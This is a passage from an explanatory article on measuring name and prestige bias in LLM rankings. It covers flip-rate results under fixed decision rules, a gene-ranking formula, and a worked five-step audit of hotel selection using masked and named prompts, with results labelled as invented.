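| Mistral-Small-24B | 5.7% | 4.1% |
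| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.7% | 6.2% |

The median reduction was 49%, but most of the models started close to the noise floor. A program that receives only "good", "fair" or "poor" is unaffected by many small variations in a model's judgement, including random ones. Part of the reduction may therefore reflect less noise rather than less bias. Repeating the punctuation and synonym test under the fixed rules would separate the two effects.

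Basu and Chakraborty suggest that GPT-5.2 did worse because it extracted features inconsistently. But the increase is uncertain. The first rate comes from 300 cases and the second from about 1,500, and a difference of that size would arise by chance about 9% of the time.

The results also varied widely by field. With fixed rules, the effect of authority swaps fell from 10.9% to zero in hiring and from 22.6% to 10.3% in finance, but rose from 0.9% to 12.2% in education. Rewording the same facts more positively or negatively had changed no education decisions when the models decided freely, but it changed 16.3% of them with the fixed rules. Basu and Chakraborty describe these education figures as residual bias, but the rules seem to have introduced it, since the models had shown almost none before. The comparison isn't exact, because two of the original models didn't take part in the second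 test. The education form includes vague features such as how well an applicant fits the programme, and a rule with a cutoff can turn a small change in one such feature into a different decision.

When the candidates' figures are already in a table, the model doesn't need to extract anything. A formula applied to the columns gives the same ranking whatever the rows are called. The difficulty is choosing the formula, and an LLM can help with that, as one did for the formula that selected Cuccarese's 100 genes per cancer. The first version of that formula, which simply took the highest of three convergence scores, ranked the average approved drug target above 68% of other genes. Later versions reached 77% and then 82%. One improvement was to discount scores based on few neighbouring genes by multiplying them by

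*1 / (1 + e^(−0.5 × (neighbours − 5)))*

which is about 0.12 for one neighbour and 0.95 for eleven. Fame can still influence such a formula, because the approved drug targets used to judge it tend to be well-studied genes.

### A worked audit

Suppose that a company wants an LLM to choose ten hotels for staff travel from a table of 50. It could check for name-driven promotion in five steps:

1. **Decide whether outside knowledge should count.** The company decides to use only the columns, since it will have to explain the choice to its staff. Meeting rooms matter, so it adds a column for them.
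2. **List the famous hotels in advance.** Choosing them after seeing the results would make chance movements look like evidence. The company lists the Hilton and the Marriott.
3. **Prepare matching prompts.** One uses real names and the other uses random codes. Both have the same instructions and the same columns, with revealing figures such as the number of rooms sorted into bins. A further version with invented names would show whether having any name at all makes a difference.
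4. **Test for re-identification.** In separate sessions, the company asks the model to name the hotels in the masked table. If it names some correctly, the company makes the revealing columns coarser and tries again.
5. **Repeat both prompts.** The company runs each one ten times in fresh sessions, using the same ten row orders for both.

The invented results below show how many times each hotel reached the top ten.

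| Hotel | Masked runs | Named runs |
|---|---|---|
| Hilton | 3 | 9 |
| Marriott | 5 | 9 |
| Larkmoor House | 8 | 3 |
| Tarn Street Inn | 6 | 1 |
| One other hotel | 8 | 8 |
| Seven other hotels | 10 each | 10 each |

Two masked runs share 8.9 of their ten hotels on average, and two named runs share 9.3. If the names had no effect, a masked run and a named run should share about as many as the average of those figures, which is 9.1. They share 8.7. A shortfall of 0.4 hotels looks trivial, even though the Hilton reached the top ten three times as often under its own name. As with flip rates, the expected shortfall depends on the squares of the changes:

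*shortfall = ½ × sum of (chance when named − chance when masked)²*

(The observed counts give 0.5 instead of 0.4, because squaring them also counts some of the random error.)

The counts for the hotels listed in advance are therefore a better test. If the Hilton's name made no difference, a gap as large as three against nine would occur only about 2% of the time. The Marriott's rise from five to nine is in the same direction, but is weaker evidence on its own.

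Because the company ruled out outside knowledge, it should use the masked rankings, or a formula if all the columns that matter are numerical. If it had allowed outside knowledge, it would need to find out what information about the Hilton the model might be using. It could then check facts such as free cancellation, add them to the table for every hotel, and run both prompts again. If the Hilton still ranked higher under its own name, those facts would not be enough to justify the higher rank.

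The company should repeat the audit whenever it changes the model or rewords the instructions. The mild instruction that Jinadu and colleagues tested made Gemma 2 9B less sensitive to prestige, but it may have made gpt-5.4 more sensitive.
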